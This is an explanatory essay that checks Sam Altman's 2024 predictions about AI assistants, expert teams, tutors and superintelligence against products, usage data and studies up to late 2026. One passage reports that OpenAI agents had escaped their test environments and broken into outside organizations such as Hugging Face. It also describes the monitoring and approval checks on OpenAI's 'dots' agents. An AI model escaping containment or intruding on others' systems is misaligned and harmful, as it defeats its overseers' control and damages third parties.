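# Sam Altman's "The Intelligence Age": what it predicted about AI assistants, expert teams, tutors and superintelligence, and how the predictions stand

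## What the essay predicted and how readers took it

*The Intelligence Age* is an essay of roughly a thousand words about what artificial intelligence will do for people in the coming decades. Sam Altman, the chief executive of ChatGPT's maker, OpenAI, published it on 23 September 2024. He predicted that AI would soon work as a personal assistant, that each person could eventually have a team of virtual experts, that children would have virtual tutors, and that superintelligence might arrive "in a few thousand days". He didn't define "superintelligence", which people in the field generally use for AI far more capable than humans at nearly all intellectual work.

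Altman published the essay on his personal website rather than OpenAI's, which led TechSpot to suggest that the superintelligence claim was not the company's official position. But the essay came out later in the same month that OpenAI released o1, a "reasoning" model that works through a problem at length before it answers. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2024) reported that the mathematician Terence Tao had likened using o1 to working with a "mediocre but not completely incompetent graduate student". OpenAI was also reportedly about to close a funding round, which Axios' *Altman's hazy AI utopia* put at around $6 billion, at a valuation of roughly $150 billion.

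In *An AI Call to Arms*, the technology writer M.G. Siegler considered whether the essay's timing was due to the o1 launch, the funding round or a wish to coin a phrase. He settled on the United Nations General Assembly, whose general debate was about to open. He thought Altman was talking mainly to governments, because OpenAI could raise almost any sum from investors but could not build power plants without the state.

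### The argument

Altman's case rests on a claim about deep learning, the method behind ChatGPT and its rivals, in which engineers train large neural networks on data. He summarizes the claim in three words, "deep learning worked", and then in fifteen, adding that it "got predictably better with scale" and that people kept giving it more resources. Scale means data and computing power ("compute"), and Altman writes that the more of both there is, the better the method gets at helping people solve hard problems.

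Altman argued that AI progress depends on compute, which depends on chips and electricity, so society has to make all of these cheap and plentiful. Otherwise, he warned, AI will become mostly a tool for rich people. In an onstage interview on the day of publication, he told Ina Fried of Axios that intelligence "too cheap to meter" was an aspiration and not a literal statement. The rest of the essay is about the prosperity he expected AI to bring. He expected disruption in the labor market but did not fear that people would run out of things to do. He closed with the example of a lamplighter, whose trade has vanished and who would find today's wealth unimaginable.

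The weak step in Altman's argument is from past to future. Deep learning had improved with scale, but he forecast that it would keep improving until it delivered everything on his list, and he supported this mostly with confidence: "Deep learning works, and we will solve the remaining problems." He did not list the remaining problems. Axios reported that a significant number of technical experts thought OpenAI's approach alone would not solve them, and that the field would need other kinds of machine learning. This is a fair objection to the argument, but it weakens the predictions less, since an assistant that coordinated someone's medical care would fulfil the forecast whatever method its makers had used.

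### The predictions and their time words

Altman scattered the forecasts through the text, and he chose a different time word for nearly every one.

| What Altman predicted | When | How firmly |
|---|---|---|
| AI that helps people accomplish much more than they could without it | "soon" | "we'll … be able to" |
| Autonomous personal assistants that carry out specific tasks, such as coordinating medical care | "soon" | "will" |
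| A personal AI team for each person, with virtual experts in different areas working together | "eventually" | "can each have" |
| Virtual tutors for "our children", in any subject, in any language, at whatever pace they need | no date | "will have" |
| Better healthcare, and any kind of software someone can imagine | no date | "we can imagine" |
| AI that helps to make better AI, and scientific progress across the board | "at some point further down the road" | "are going to" |
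| A significant change in labor markets | "in the coming years" | "we expect" |
| Superintelligence | "in a few thousand days" | "it is possible"; "it may take longer"; "confident we'll get there" |
| Fixing the climate, a space colony, the discovery of all of physics | "eventually" | "will" |

Only the predictions in the first two rows include the word "soon". More than two years later, it is reasonable to ask whether they have come true, and to count it against Altman if they have not. The prediction of an expert team for everyone includes the word "eventually", so events can confirm it but cannot yet refute it.

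The sentence about assistants covers both easy and hard work. "Specific tasks" could mean booking a table, while coordinating medical care means dealing with records, appointments and several offices that do not share information. The word "each" in the sentence about teams makes it a forecast about access as well as invention. "Our children" could mean the children who were in school in 2024 or the next generation at large. Altman wrote that the tutors "can provide" instruction in any subject, but not that pupils would learn more from it. He presumably expected the tutors to teach them something.

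### How retelling hardened the text

Many readers met the essay through someone else's summary, and the summaries tended to drop its hedges. On the day of publication, SiliconANGLE's *Sam Altman says superintelligence is on the way* (2024) reported Altman as saying that the world "will have superintelligence" in a few thousand days, and left his admission that it might take longer to the next paragraph. VentureBeat's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman anticipates superintelligence soon* put "soon" in the headline, a word Altman had used only for assistants and other helpful AI. Two days after the essay appeared, John Clark (2024) quoted the superintelligence sentence without its opening words, "It is possible that", in a mailing-list post with the same title as the essay. Chris Morris (2024) kept the uncertainty in *Sam Altman says AI superintelligence could be just 'a few thousand days' away*, with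 "could" in the headline and "possible" in the quotation.

Some readers also changed the essay's nearer-term predictions when they summarised them. In *ChatGPT's critique of OpenAI CEO Sam Altman's vision of the AI future*, the blogger Marton Trencseni (2024) used o1-mini, a smaller relative of o1, to criticise the essay. The post opens with a summary, apparently written by the model, in which deep learning will "soon" give individuals their personal AI teams. Altman had written "eventually". The Decoder's *OpenAI chief Sam Altman predicts "Intelligence Age" will bring "next leap in prosperity"* also used "soon" for the teams and applied it to customized education, which Altman had not dated. TechRound told its readers that every student can have a tutor that knows exactly how to teach them, and that the tutors could narrow the gap between privileged pupils and the rest. Altman may well hope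 so, but his sentence about tutors does not mention that gap.

How readers remember the forecasts affects how they grade them. Those who remember the promise as "soon everyone will have a team of experts" will fault Altman for missing a deadline he never set, while those who remember only "it may take longer" will never count a forecast as missed.

### Four questions

Altman's predictions lack specific dates and thresholds, which leaves far too much to the grader's judgment. Looking at the same world, an admirer could cite a product launch as proof that the assistant prediction came true, while a critic could cite a neighbor who has never used an assistant as proof that it failed. A prediction that half of American adults will use an AI assistant every week by the end of 2026 would be specific enough to turn out wrong.

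Each prediction can be split into four questions that evidence can answer: whether the thing exists, whether most people can get it, whether they use it, and whether it has the effect that made it worth predicting. A working product answers the first question. Prices, age limits and lists of supported countries and languages help answer the second, and usage figures help answer the third. The fourth needs controlled studies, ideally randomized trials, in which researchers assign people or classes to a treatment by chance so that they can attribute a difference in results to it. A yes to one question doesn't guarantee a yes to the next. A company might build an excellent AI tutor and give it away, but pupils might ignore it, or use it every evening to finish their homework without learning anything.

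In 2025 Altman published a second essay in the same vein, "The Gentle Singularity". Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and persistent critic of the bet on scaling up AI models, asked whether Elizabeth Holmes had made ever bigger promises in the same way. Holmes founded Theranos, the blood-testing company that collapsed after investigators exposed its claims. Joe Wilkins reports in *Sam Altman Goes Off at AI Skeptic* that Altman answered that OpenAI had hundreds of millions of happy users and the fifth biggest website in the world, and concluded, "we deliver". Marcus replied that he had no problem with the commercial achievements, but objected that the hype had massively overstated what the technology could do.

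Altman was answering the question about use, and Marcus was asking the one about effect. Both could have been right. Hundreds of millions of users is strong evidence that people want a product and quite weak evidence that it does what its maker once said it would. (Altman did add that people were talking about the biggest change to their productivity ever, which is at least the right kind of claim, but a report of what people say is no measurement.)

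### The reception

Some readers liked the essay. Ralph Losey (2024), a lawyer who writes about AI and said he admired Altman, called the predictions of virtual experts and tutors well supported. Chris McKay, in *Conviction and the Path to The Intelligence Age*, urged readers to commit as many resources as they could to reaching the future Altman described. McKay also reported that Ethan Mollick, a Wharton School professor who studies how people use AI, called the essay a victory lap, possibly a premature one. Capital Brief's *Altman's AI utopia* used the same phrase.

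Even friendly readers had reservations, including about AI tutors. In *Sam Altman's The Intelligence Age*, the software developer Manton Reece (2024) was sure that some of the vision of personalized education would come true. But Reece had been rereading *The Diamond Age*, Neal Stephenson's novel about a girl, Nell, who is educated by an interactive book, and was struck by Miranda, a woman who cares so much that she rearranges her life to help raise Nell. Reece concluded that AI is nothing without parents and teachers to guide it, which is also a prediction and is easier to test than Altman's.

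#### Was it a sales pitch?

The most common complaint was that Altman was selling something. Axios observed that OpenAI's funding round gave him plenty of incentive to describe how valuable AI could become, and TechSpot thought the round might have prompted the "hyperbolic" post. *Tech money and people*, in the newsletter The Algorithmic Bridge, called the essay an investor pitch presented as a philosophical one. BGR told readers not to make fools of themselves by believing it, and quoted the computer scientist Grady Booch, who said AI hype served to "inflate valuations" and distract from the real work in computing. Marcus circulated a copy full of corrections and called the essay "a sales piece, not a work of science". In April 2026, Ars Technica's *What the heck is wrong with our AI overlords?* still described many of Altman's statements as more like "hustles" or "pitches" than attempts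 to think about the future.

SiliconANGLE replied to Marcus that the essay did not seem to claim to be a work of science. A better reply is that Altman's fundraising motive to exaggerate is a reason to give his confidence little weight as evidence, but not a reason to believe the opposite of what he said. Altman had also seen unreleased OpenAI models that his critics had not. Axios paraphrased his message to the technical community as a plea to trust a man who was seeing unbelievable things on the way. Because he was well informed but had a strong incentive to exaggerate, readers in 2024 could do little except wait to see whether he was right.

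#### Was it too vague to be wrong?

Axios found Altman's answers "long on enthusiasm but short on specifics", and the publicist Ed Zitron called them drivel. Siegler, who broadly agreed with the essay, noted that it gave no firm date for superintelligence. It said only that superintelligence was "possible" in "a few thousand days", which is a wide range, and that "it may take longer". But Siegler also defended the essay on the grounds that Altman was offering a rough timetable and nobody had a good basis for a precise one.

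That defense works less well for assistants than for superintelligence, because OpenAI was building the assistants and Altman could have named a year, a task and a success rate. Siegler also counted it in the essay's favor that vague timelines lower the risk of seeming to under-deliver, but this was what the critics were complaining about.

"The Intelligence Age" describes a team of AI experts "working together" but doesn't explain how they would do it. That omission looks more important now than it did then. Trencseni drew some thirty criticisms of the essay out of o1-mini by having it pose as a historian, a mathematician, a nuclear physicist and so on. One was that getting several AI agents to work together raises hard problems, because they must share information and avoid conflicts.

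Other critics found the vagueness familiar. David Karpf (2024), who studies technology and politics, called the essay "textbook Silicon Valley mythmaking", the kind of story in which someone has already solved the hard problems and only details remain. He heard the same story in the dot-com boom of the 1990s, in nanotechnology in the 2000s, and in cryptocurrency and robotics in the 2010s. The dot-com example only partly supports him, because after the crash the internet went on to do much of what its promoters had promised, though later and often through other companies. Axios made the milder and more defensible point that steam, electricity, cars and the internet each changed the world, but none of them solved its stubborn problems in the way their promoters had predicted.

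#### What did it leave out?

Some readers thought the essay's most serious omission was the risk of catastrophe. Many experts fear that a superintelligent AI could turn against its makers and threaten civilization, and Axios complained that Altman did not bother to answer this fear. He wrote of "extremely high-stakes challenges" and of risks to navigate, but the downside he gave as an example was AI's effect on the labor market. Axios also raised nearer dangers, pointing out that Altman's "we" includes bad people, who would get teams of experts too. It relayed a scenario from Todor Markov, a safety researcher who had recently left OpenAI, in which a company cherry-picks its safety tests and releases the model, and a terrorist uses it to build a bioweapon.

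The best reply is that Altman and OpenAI had discussed all this at length elsewhere. In July 2023 the company announced a "superalignment" team to work on controlling AI much smarter than people, and promised it 20% of the computing power it had secured to date. TechSpot mentioned this in its report on the essay, along with OpenAI's warning that superintelligence could lead to the disempowerment of humanity or even to extinction. Platformer's *Sam Altman's second thoughts*, a later and critical piece, grants that he has talked about the risks of AI consistently for a decade. Critics therefore can't fairly accuse him of ignoring the risks in general, but they can fault the essay for omitting them, because someone who read only this essay would think the main thing to worry about was jobs.

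Readers also criticized the essay's treatment of society. In The Conversation's *In a new manifesto, OpenAI's Sam Altman envisions an AI utopia* (2024), whose headline also included the phrase "glaring blind spots", the historian Hallam Stevens found the essay "remarkably hyperbolic" even by the standards of AI hype. Other writers named specific blind spots. McKay, though enthusiastic, responded to Altman's lamplighter example by pointing out that the lamplighter was surrounded by unimaginable prosperity in his own day too, and had no access to it. James Temple, writing in MIT Technology Review (2024), objected to the promise of "fixing the climate". He wrote that no one is in a position to make that promise and that it misunderstood the problem, because technical breakthroughs alone cannot stop global warming. Altman's qualifiers "eventually" and "incrementally" do little to answer Temple,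 whose objection to relying on technical breakthroughs alone applies however long they take.

Altman's essay partly addressed distribution by calling for more compute, so that prices would fall and more people would have access. OpenAI offered a more political answer in April 2026 with a 13-page paper, "Industrial Policy for the Intelligence Age", which proposed rethinking everything from the tax system to the length of the workday. Fortune's *Sam Altman says AI superintelligence is so big* (2026) reported that many of the paper's readers were asking how much to trust OpenAI's words and motives, and that critics called the ideas a cover for "regulatory nihilism".

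## Do people have AI assistants and teams of AI experts?

Earlier in 2024, Altman described the assistant he wanted in an interview with MIT Technology Review, *Sam Altman says helpful agents are poised to become AI’s killer function*. It would be a "super-competent colleague" that knew everything about his life, including every email and conversation. It would do some tasks instantly, go off and attempt the harder ones, and come back if it had questions. He called the ChatGPT of the time "incredibly dumb" compared with what was coming. He doubted that the assistant would need a new device, since it could run in the cloud.

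OpenAI has since built much of this. Its products are agents, AI systems that use software tools to carry out multi-step tasks by themselves instead of only answering questions. The company launched a general-purpose agent on 17 July 2025. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT agent* (2025) included a sample request to plan a Japanese breakfast for four and buy the ingredients. In April 2026, OpenAI introduced workspace agents for organizations, which keep working while their users are offline (Ubergizmo, 2026). ChatGPT Work, an agent for research, files and other office tasks, followed in July. On 29 September 2026, OpenAI introduced "dots", personal agents that are always on.

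At the launch, Altman said people could delegate to a dot as they would to "a high agency engineer or a chief of staff", according to CBS News' *Sam Altman unveils "dots," OpenAI's new AI personal agent*. Dots launched two years and six days after the essay, and ChatGPT agent came out less than ten months after it. Altman had predicted assistants "soon", and his timing was good.

### How a dot works

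A user creates a dot in ChatGPT, gives it a goal and decides what it may do without asking. The dot runs on OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra model and has its own cloud computer with a web browser, but at first it has access to nothing else. When a task requires another tool, the dot asks for permission. In *OpenAI's Dots*, a first look for the Apple-focused site MacStories, Voorhees (2026) found these requests natural and well paced.

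Riley (2026), in *OpenAI launches Dots, always-on AI agents in ChatGPT*, reported that, with permission, a dot can connect to more than 4,000 apps through OpenAI's plugins and work directly on its owner's laptop. The owner can message or call it in ChatGPT, or reach it through the workplace chat programs Slack and Teams, without explaining the project again each time. The dot keeps working after the owner closes the chat, and sends progress updates and questions.

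A dot sometimes starts work without being asked. One early tester had forgotten to bill a publication, and his dot detected the omission, prepared the invoice and held it for his approval. *OpenAI's answer to Meta Muse is a cute AI agent* (Keverenge, 2026) describes an OpenAI demo in which a user is working through dinner. The dot checks the calendar, offers two food deliveries with prices, and places the order only after the user approves it.

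Several rules limit what a dot can do alone. When it has no assigned task and is looking for ways to help, it can read the owner's connected apps but can't send or change anything through them. Any action that could affect an account or share information must first pass an automatic check called auto-review, and a separate monitoring system can pause or stop the dot. Owners can also block certain actions or require approval for them, and they can watch the work and redirect it. The owner must always do some jobs, such as changing a password. OpenAI tells people to review consequential work because dots "can still make mistakes".

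OpenAI had reason to be careful. Wright (2026), in *With Dots, OpenAI Wants You to Stop Being Afraid*, wrote that the company had been "in triage mode" for months after reports that its agents had escaped their test environments and broken into outside organizations, including Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. Engadget used the subheading "Sure, seems safe" on its report, *Dots are OpenAI's new personal agents* (Bonifacic, 2026).

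All this makes a dot less autonomous than the essay's "autonomous personal assistants" might suggest. But a human assistant would also be expected to ask before spending the boss's money, so the approval rules don't seem a good reason to mark the prediction wrong. A dot falls further short of the assistant described in the 2024 interview, because it knows only what its owner has connected or told it, not "absolutely everything".

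### What early testers found

The American Bazaar's *OpenAI’s new AI agent has a ‘slow morning’* (2026) reported that the agent stumbled in a live demonstration at its launch, which raised questions about its reliability. One bad demo is weak evidence about a product, though it's fair to expect a company to demonstrate the tasks it is most confident the product can do.

Voorhees, who named his dot Puck, is a better witness because he used it for real work, and he used it more as the days went by. His complaints were mostly about convenience. A dot can connect to only one Mac at a time, and the owner has to authorize each Mac in person, which is awkward for someone in a coffee shop with two computers at home. The conversation with a dot soon grows long and can't be searched. He also found Spaces, the feature where people and ChatGPT edit documents together, a bit buggy. His biggest complaint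 was that each person can have only one dot.

These complaints come from somebody who has an assistant and wants a better one. On the first of the four questions, then, the assistant clearly exists for a technology writer with a paid account.

### Who can get an assistant

Dots are much harder to get than ChatGPT. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes* (2026), the company first offered them to adults on two paid plans, Pro and Business Premium. Large organizations got a test version that administrators have to switch on. Pro subscribers in the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the UK couldn't get one at launch. Pro comes in tiers: Pro 200 costs $200 a month, the new Pro 500 costs $500, and Pro 100 presumably costs $100. For the first month OpenAI didn't count a dot's work against the plan's usage allowance, and it promised to announce terms later.

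Less capable or less persistent agents are cheaper. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Launches ChatGPT Agent That Executes Complex Workflows* reported that ChatGPT Work was available on every plan in the desktop app, including the free one. Meta released Muse, a rival to dots, in the United States on 8 September 2026. Muse also runs on a dedicated cloud computer, and Meta said that most of what people use it for is free, with subscriptions for heavier users. Wright noted that it quickly rose to the top of one of the App Store's lists.

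OpenAI and Meta have many competitors. In March, Fortune (2026) described a rush into agents after OpenClaw, a free program that turns any AI model into an agent, went viral. Perplexity released Computer, and Microsoft Copilot Tasks. Anthropic has Cowork, and Voorhees mentions Grok Bot, which lets one person run several agents. With so many companies competing for the same customers, a basic assistant is likely to stay cheap. An American with a computer can already get one for free, though OpenAI's always-on version costs as much as a car payment.

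### Can it coordinate medical care?

Altman's example of an assistant's work was coordinating medical care. A full test would cover everything from finding a specialist to following up with the insurer.

ChatGPT has a Health tab where people can connect their health information. Since 28 September 2026, they have been able to select a chart, metric or record and get a personal explanation of it. This may be very useful to someone who has just received blood results, but it only answers questions. OpenAI's release notes from late September to the end of October list no feature that books a doctor, transfers a record or deals with an insurer.

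A dot does have some of the necessary features. It has a browser and can connect to a calendar, and OpenAI advertises it for scheduling meetings and arranging travel, so a determined owner might well get it to book an appointment through a clinic's website. The harder steps depend on people outside the owner's control. A receptionist may refuse to discuss a patient with a piece of software, and hospitals that don't share records with each other are unlikely to share them with a dot. Altman's general prediction about assistants has come true, but his example remains unproven until someone shows an assistant taking a patient through a referral from start to finish.

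### From one assistant to a team

OpenAI told Voorhees that it plans to offer several dots per person, which would be a step toward the essay's team of virtual experts. According to Bonifacic's headline, the change would come "soon". The company also argued that nobody needs more than one, because GPT-6 Astra is a generalist strong enough to make specialists unnecessary. Voorhees suspected that the real reason for the limit of one was a shortage of server capacity.

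OpenAI's argument has some merit. Human teams exist largely because no one person can learn law, medicine and accounting, while a single model can be passably good at all of them. One generalist could therefore fulfil the essay's promise, and its picture of separate experts conferring may be wrong. But Voorhees had a more practical reason for wanting several dots. He wanted to run large projects side by side without mixing them up in one conversation, with a head dot coordinating the others.

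Parts of what the essay predicted are on sale. Since 16 October 2026, GPT-6 Pro, available to Pro subscribers in ChatGPT, has been able to run several agents at once on different parts of a task. Users can open each finished part to see what the agent did. Perplexity's Computer coordinates 19 different AI models. Riley reported that OpenAI had also previewed specialist agents for jobs such as procurement and invoice processing, each with its own identity and credentials. These specialist agents are the closest thing yet to the essay's virtual experts, but employers deploy them, with OpenAI's engineers helping to set them up.

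Programmers are furthest along. In July 2026 Jarred Sumner published "Rewriting Bun in Rust", an account of moving Bun, a tool for running JavaScript programs, to the programming language Rust. The program had about 535,000 lines of code, and the job took 11 days, with one engineer supervising Claude, Anthropic's AI model. Anthropic owns Bun, so Sumner had a stake in the result, but a working program of that size is hard to fake.

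The Bun port only partly supports another item in the essay's list, the ability to create any kind of software someone can imagine. A port starts from an existing program, so the engineer can check whether the new version behaves like the old one, which isn't possible for software that someone has only imagined. The supervisor was also an expert. The port shows that AI can give a skilled engineer the output of a large team, but the essay promised a team to people who are not skilled engineers.

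OpenAI's own researchers are another example of experts with AI teams. In its November 2026 report "Research acceleration: The jagged frontier", the company estimated that in October its agents completed, without help, 46% of the research tasks staff gave them that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. Success rates varied by type of work, from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing the code that serves models to users.

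A 46% success rate is very useful to a researcher, who can spot the failures and redo them, but less useful to someone who has asked a virtual lawyer about a lease and can't tell whether the answer is good. The researchers also chose which tasks to hand over, and presumably held back some they thought hopeless, so the rate for all their work of that length could be lower.

### What a team costs

According to the same OpenAI report, the median researcher used $2,400 of AI a day at the list prices an outside customer would pay. Over 250 working days, that is $600,000 a year.

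A Pro 200 subscription costs $2,400 a year, as much as the median OpenAI researcher's usage costs each working day. Pro 500, the most expensive personal plan, costs $6,000 a year, equal to two and a half working days of that usage.

The comparison somewhat understates the value of subscriptions, because subscribers don't pay list prices and a plan's allowance may be worth more than the plan costs. OpenAI doesn't charge itself list prices either, and its staff have no limit on how much they use. A family's team of AI experts might look at a tax return in April and a rash in June, which should cost a tiny fraction of $2,400 a day.

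Still, Altman had warned of AI becoming a tool for rich people, and the gap between $600,000 and $2,400 is what the early stage of that would look like. Someone who can spend $600,000 a year on help can already hire several human experts. Fidji Simo, an OpenAI executive, made a related point in favor of agents in *A new paradigm of proactive, steerable AI*, observing that wealthy people have always had assistants who understand their preferences and anticipate their needs. A free Muse or a $200 dot brings some of that help to people who could never have paid a human for it. So AI is narrowing the gap in who has an assistant, but it is also creating a new gap between people who can put hundreds of thousands of dollars' worth of agents on a problem and people who can't.

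Lower prices may close the new gap, as Altman hoped, but they may also lead the heaviest users to use more. *The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, 2026) found that the median researcher at OpenAI generated more than 50 times as much AI output in June 2026 as in November 2025. If the heaviest users' use keeps growing like that, a price cut that gives the public the kind of AI team those users had a year earlier will leave the public about as far behind as before.

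### How many people use agents

ChatGPT has more than 1.2 billion weekly users, according to IT之家's *OpenAI宣布ChatGPT周活跃用户超12亿，AI加速走向工作场景* (2026), a Chinese news report on OpenAI's September conference. Most of them use it as a chatbot. ChatGPT Work and Codex together had over 35 million weekly users, equal to about 3% of the ChatGPT total.

Codex began in April 2025 as an agent for programmers and has since spread to other office work. Johnston and colleagues, most of whom work for OpenAI, used its records to compare three groups in the four weeks to 11 June 2026. They counted how many active users of either ChatGPT or Codex had used Codex at all, and how much of the AI's output came from Codex. (They measured output in tokens, the small chunks of text that models read and write.)

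| Group | Share who used Codex | Codex's share of output |
|---|---|---|
| People with personal accounts, free or paid | under 1% | 16.5% |
| People with accounts through an organization | 17.3% | 63.3% |
| OpenAI's own staff | almost all | 99.8% |

Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI says 98% of its employees now use Codex agents*, gave a figure for "almost all" and noted that all the figures came from OpenAI itself. That is a reason for caution about the growth rates, but a company selling agents has little motive to invent the finding that fewer than 1% of its personal users use them.

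Axios' *AI agents are here for real this time* (2026) reported that 25.6% of a sample of individual Codex users had delegated at least one task that would take an experienced person more than eight hours. An AI model estimated the times, and the sample included only people who let OpenAI train on their data. Johnston and colleagues report that more than 10% of Codex users run three or more agents at once at some point each week. This is probably the best available count of people who have something like a personal AI team, but Codex users are a small group.

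The wide gap between the groups seems to come partly from how well organizations are set up to support AI use. Wharton Human-AI Research's *From Asking to Doing* concludes that adoption depends more on this than on the technology. Johnston and colleagues reason similarly that if only the model's quality mattered, use should be much the same wherever the same model is available. But the groups also differ in what they need. Office workers have documents and data to process all day, while many people with personal accounts want a recipe or a second opinion on a text message, and a chatbot is fine for that.

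#### Are agents just too new?

A defender of the prediction could fairly reply that these figures are out of date. They stop a month before ChatGPT Work came out, when most people saw the main agent on offer as a tool for programmers. Later numbers support this reply. OpenAI's *Codex is becoming a productivity tool for everyone* (2026) reported 5 million weekly Codex users in early June, about a fifth of them knowledge workers rather than developers. On 21 July, OpenAI announced 10 million users for Codex and ChatGPT Work combined. 鲍, in *OpenAI智能体用户突破1000万，ChatGPT Work发布后需求翻倍*, credited the launch of ChatGPT Work and noted that the number was still a tiny part of ChatGPT's audience. By the end of September, the combined total was 35 million, three and a half times the July figure.

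Some of that growth is less certain than it looks. 字母榜's *每天增长100万用户，Codex总算扬眉吐气了* (2026) complained in July that OpenAI had not said what made a user "active", or over what period. OpenAI was also resetting everyone's usage limits each time it passed another million users, which encourages people to come back. The September figure is at least explicitly weekly.

The reply is also incomplete, because ChatGPT agent, which could already shop for breakfast, came out in July 2025, and people on free plans got access to Codex months before ChatGPT Work existed. The public had some chance to take up agents before the summer of 2026, and mostly didn't. Use seems to have been negligible until July 2026 and to have grown very quickly since. Three months of data isn't enough to tell whether it will reach a third of ChatGPT's users or stall at a twentieth. OpenAI has published no figure for dots alone.

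### Do the assistants help?

Good evidence on this question is scarce. Much of OpenAI's data measures activity. For instance, the median employee in a legal role at OpenAI generated 13 times as much AI output in June 2026 as in November 2025, but a lawyer who produces 13 times as many words has not necessarily done more useful work.

Johnston and colleagues cite studies that come closer. In a 2025 field experiment, Dillon and colleagues gave workers an AI tool built into their email, meeting and writing software. The workers saved a meaningful amount of time, especially on email, but there was little sign that the number or mix of their tasks changed. The tool was an earlier, simpler kind of assistant than a dot. In 2026, Yang and colleagues matched similar tasks across two Perplexity products and found that people finished sooner with Computer, the more autonomous one, than with the search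 tool. Demirer and colleagues suggest that savings like these may add up to less than they seem, because when AI speeds up one step of a job, the human steps after it become the bottleneck.

None of this tests an always-on assistant in an ordinary person's life. Researchers could test one fairly easily by giving dots to a random half of a few thousand volunteers and asking both groups after six months how many appointments they had missed, how many bills they had paid late and how many hours they had spent on paperwork. They would also have to count the hours owners spent checking the dot's work, since that reduces the time saved.

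## Do children have AI tutors, and do they learn from them?

Researchers have tested AI tutors far more thoroughly than AI assistants. An AI tutor is a program built on a language model that teaches through dialogue, usually by giving hints instead of answers. Altman predicted tutors for any subject, in any language. This had partly come true by 2023, the year before his essay, when Khan Academy, a nonprofit that offers online lessons and exercises, launched an AI tutor called Khanmigo.

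### Who can get a tutor, and for what

Khanmigo works alongside Khan Academy's exercises. Pupils can ask it about the question they are working on or bring it a problem from elsewhere, according to *Methodologies for Improving the Quality of AI Tutoring in K-12 Education* (Udeshi, Khazenzon and colleagues, 2026). It handles math, science, essay writing and the humanities. It is supposed to withhold the answer to an exercise until the pupil has tried the question.

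The big chatbots have tutoring modes too. ChatGPT has study mode, which responds with leading questions, and Google's Gemini has Guided Learning. These modes run inside general-purpose chatbots, so they can attempt almost any subject in any language the chatbot supports, which is close to what Altman described. Specialist tutors cover less; Goblins, for example, is a math tutor for schools that works in Spanish and six other languages.

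Price is not much of an obstacle. In *One Click Away*, Oreopoulos and Low (2026) put the cost of a school program with Khanmigo at roughly $15 per pupil a year, whereas intensive human tutoring often costs several thousand dollars.

School policy matters more, and a pupil's access at school depends heavily on the district. According to Accelerate's *Classroom AI Is Finally Being Put to the Test* (2026), Miami-Dade in Florida has given Gemini to more than 105,000 high school pupils, while New York City and Los Angeles moved to restrict generative AI in classrooms around the start of the 2026 school year. Pupils under such restrictions can still use a chatbot on their phones, but they have to choose the tutoring mode over the ordinary one, which will do the homework for them.

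Many pupils seem to prefer having a chatbot do their schoolwork for them. *The Evidence Base on AI in K-12* (Walker, Fesler and colleagues, 2026), a Stanford research review, describes a study of 3.2 million interactions with ALEKS, a math practice program. After ChatGPT came out, older students spent less time on problems they could easily paste into a chatbot than on graph problems they couldn't. In later supervised tests, their odds of correctly answering the problems that were easy to paste fell by about 25% relative to the graph problems.

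### The Tennessee trial

Oreopoulos and Low ran what they believe is the largest and longest experiment with an AI tutoring program in public schools. It covered 18 middle schools in Hamilton County, Tennessee, from 2024 to 2026. The pupils were behind in math and already had a daily remedial session of 25 to 40 minutes. In each school, the researchers randomly assigned one or two of the three grades to spend that time on Khan Academy with Khanmigo. The other grades kept their usual mix of teaching, worksheets and other math software.

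The pupils assigned to Khanmigo gained about 0.06 standard deviations (SD) a year more than the others, and 0.08 SD in the second year, when they practiced most. The standard deviation measures how widely scores are spread, and researchers use it to compare effects across tests. These averages include pupils who caught up and left the remedial program. The implied gain for a full year of participation was 0.14 SD.

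Those are respectable gains for math software, but earlier research found about the same gains per hour from Khan Academy without an AI tutor. Oreopoulos and Low write that "nothing in the achievement data requires the AI tutor to explain it."

In *Students didn't get answers from Khanmigo. They didn't want its questions, either*, Barshay (2026) concluded that Khanmigo "didn't add anything". That goes a little beyond the evidence, because no group in the trial used Khan Academy without Khanmigo, and the researchers say they can't rule out that the tutor contributed.

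Oreopoulos, Liut and colleagues (2026) made the missing comparison in a companion experiment, *Making AI Tutoring Productive*, in which pupils practiced math on a computer with or without an AI tutor. According to Walker and colleagues, it involved 6,997 pupils in 20 schools. After a mistake, pupils with the tutor were more likely to get their next attempt right, but they worked more slowly and finished fewer questions. They did no better overall on a later test. The most encouraging result was a marginal gain on material they had practiced, which came when pupils had to answer three questions in a row correctly before moving on. So Barshay's conclusion is probably roughly right.

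#### What the pupils did with Khanmigo

The way pupils used the tutor may explain why it made so little difference. According to message records from the second year, 96% of pupils tried it at least once, but the median pupil messaged it on only a third of practice days, and in only 17% of the exercise sessions in which they made a mistake. Most messages were answers of a word or two, or clicks on suggested prompts, and only 14.5% contained a mathematical question or a step of reasoning. Chalkbeat reported that many pupils sent off-topic messages or tried to talk Khanmigo into giving them the answer.

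Few people with personal ChatGPT accounts had taken up agents by mid-2026 either, but they had no time set aside for it. The Tennessee pupils had free software, a scheduled half-hour session and a teacher in the room. Use has been even lower elsewhere. LA School Report's *AI Tutors Not Yet a Replacement for Humans, Research Says* describes a study of another AI tutoring program, in which pupils averaged about two minutes a week in one district and five in another, instead of the two 30-minute sessions they were supposed to do.

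### Better and worse results elsewhere

The best result for AI tutors comes from a study by the company Handshake AI. *StudentBench* (Northcutt, Hasmani and colleagues, 2026) tested 2,383 people, mostly students aged 18 to 23, on questions written to match the GRE, an exam for admission to American graduate schools. Each person took a test, spent an hour with an AI tutor, a human tutor or unrelated educational videos, and then took a second test with different questions.

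People with an AI tutor improved by about 6 percentage points more than those who watched the videos, or 1.5 to 2 more correct answers out of 27. Human tutors did better than AI tutors by 0.58 points, a gap small enough to meet the researchers' standard for equivalence. The results met that standard for the math questions and for both sections combined, but not for the verbal questions alone. One of the AI tutors that matched the humans, Google's small Gemma 4 31B model, cost about 7 cents a session. The researchers priced a human tutor at $75 an hour, which made the AI 918 times cheaper per point gained.

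This is a remarkable result for an hour's teaching, but the second test came right after the lesson, so it didn't measure how much anyone remembered a month later. The study also had no group that only worked through practice questions, without a tutor. If practice produced most of the gain, as it seems to have in Tennessee, human and AI tutors could have had equal results because neither added much to it.

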